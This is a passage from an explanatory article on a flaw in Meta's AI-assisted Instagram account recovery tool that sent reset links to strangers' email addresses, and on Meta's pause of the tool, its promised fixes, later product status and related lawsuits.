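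Meta came closer to an answer in its letter of June 5, when it told Nebraska that it had removed the faulty code from the live service. If that was true, a script would have had nothing to exploit, with or without the button. Misleading an attorney general also carries more legal risk than posting something vague on social media. But Meta did not mention the claims about the button or deny that anyone had lost an account after May 31.

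The reports of continuing takeovers appear to date from the first week of June. If the flaw had stayed open for long after so much publicity, many more victims would probably have come forward.

### How Meta could disable a tool and leave its products on

The week after Meta wrote to the states, Isaac and Tan reported on the internal documents. Meta's response looks much smaller in those documents, which show that it paused IG Forgot Password Chat and left all its products on.

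Both accounts can be true if Meta's letter refers only to the Instagram recovery tool. Meta could turn off that tool and still let a logged-in Facebook user ask the assistant to change a privacy setting. The experiment's name suggests it did the same job as HTS, so the two documents may describe the same shutdown.

"Disabled" and "paused" differ less than they seem to. Meta told Nebraska what steps it would take before "re-launching the tool", so it did not present the shutdown as permanent.

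Some coverage made the shutdown sound broader than it was. This Week in Security wrote that Meta had disabled "the AI chatbot for now", which a reader could take to mean the whole assistant.

The two accounts could still conflict in one way. According to the internal documents, all other entry points, meaning the places where users can start a request, would stay available. If users could reach the same recovery system from both Instagram's login screen and a help page, closing the chat on the login screen would leave the help page open. That would be safe if Meta had removed the faulty code, because neither route could then reach it. Meta has not explained how many entry points led to that code.

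Isaac and Tan concluded that Meta had decided against major changes to its AI plans. In the same month, Meta introduced a "business agent" that companies can use for bookings and other customer service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One employee wrote to colleagues that attackers were always adapting and that "security testing is a continuous process". That is true, but the Instagram flaw did not require a new kind of attack, and a routine test should have found it.

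### What Meta promised before a relaunch

Meta told Nebraska that it would repair the check before relaunching HTS. The system would have to compare the email address in a request with "existing account information" before starting a password reset.

Meta described the flaw as sending links to addresses "not previously associated with the account", so the repaired check might accept old addresses as well as the current one. This would help Dana if a thief had replaced her address with his. It could also help the thief after she got the account back, because his address would then be an old one. Meta would then need to exclude addresses that an attacker had added and others that no longer belong, such as that of a former employee who ran a shop's Instagram account.

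Meta also said it was reviewing "similar account recovery flows" across its platforms. This Week in Security described this as a check of Meta's other chatbots, but the review could include ordinary web forms with no AI and would leave out chatbots that only answer questions about settings.

Meta set no deadline for the repair or the review and did not promise to publish the results. It also did not commit in the letter to detecting the next flaw sooner, although this one had gone unnoticed for six weeks. One simple safeguard would be to count the reset links sent to addresses that have never been on the account. If the check works, that number should be zero, so even one link would be reason to investigate.

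### What had changed by December 2026

The evidence on Meta's plans gets thinner after June. This table gives the date of the latest evidence for each one.

| Plan | Latest known status | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relaunch of HTS | Off until Meta repairs the email check | June 5 |
| IG Forgot Password Chat | Paused | Week of June 8 |
| Review of similar recovery flows | Under way, with no results found | June 5 |
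| Actions on Instagram | "Coming soon" | September 21 |
| Login help beyond select cases in the US and Canada | "Coming soon" | September 21 |

An archive stored the copy of Meta's product page in September, but Meta may have written the text months earlier. The page still had the uncorrected claim that the assistant was available globally, so Meta evidently does not keep it fully up to date. Even so, a company usually advertises a feature it has been promising for six months, so Meta probably had not brought the actions to Instagram by then. No later announcement of them has turned up.

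Meta has not linked this delay to the takeovers. It might have become more cautious about letting a chatbot change Instagram accounts, or the work might have taken longer than expected. In March it promised the Instagram actions only for "the future", so it did not miss a deadline.

It is particularly unclear whether the assistant can help someone locked out of Instagram. In September, Meta was still advertising login help for some people in the US and Canada, without mentioning that it had shut down an Instagram recovery tool in May. The offer may have been out of date if HTS provided that help on Instagram, but the help may have continued throughout if it ran on a different system. Dana would do better to start with Instagram's recovery page than to count on the assistant.

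### A separate assistant for developers

On August 4, Meta also made a separate product, the Meta AI Developer Assistant, the main source of support for people who build apps and services with its tools. Lieberman (2026) wrote in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* that developers could describe a problem and get an immediate answer instead of submitting a ticket and waiting. Meta expected all developers to have the assistant by mid-September.

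Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option*, called this a step toward fully automating Meta's support. Lieberman's examples involve explaining things, such as why Meta might reject an app or which documents a business needs. These tasks are less risky than account recovery because a wrong answer could waste a developer's time but would not give a stranger the developer's account.

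Lieberman also reported "considerable increases" in the share of apps that passed review the first time after developers used an earlier version for business messaging. She gave no figures, and developers who use an assistant may be more careful to begin with. The result concerns a different product, so it provides little evidence about the support assistant on Facebook and Instagram.

### Investigations and lawsuits

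As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced an investigation into the takeovers. Regulators often investigate without saying so, and Meta's letters to the states are not evidence for or against an investigation, because companies have to report many kinds of data breach whether or not anyone is investigating.

No lawsuit over the takeovers has come to light either, but an older case concerns the problem Dana has with her stolen Facebook account. Facebook users sued Meta after hackers took over and misused their accounts. On January 26, 2026, Judge William H. Orrick dismissed all their claims because they had not identified a promise in Meta's terms of service that the company had broken. He allowed them to file a revised complaint, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) explains.

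The new version seems to have gone better. Yuan (2026) reported on July 15, in *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward*, that the judge had indicated he would probably let the users pursue their claims that Meta failed to help them recover their accounts. He had not yet ruled, and a favorable ruling at this stage would only let the users try to prove their case.

The Instagram victims could make a more direct argument, because Meta's own system sent the reset links to strangers. They would still have to show that this harmed them, which could be difficult for people who got their accounts back quickly, especially because Meta does not know what the attackers viewed.
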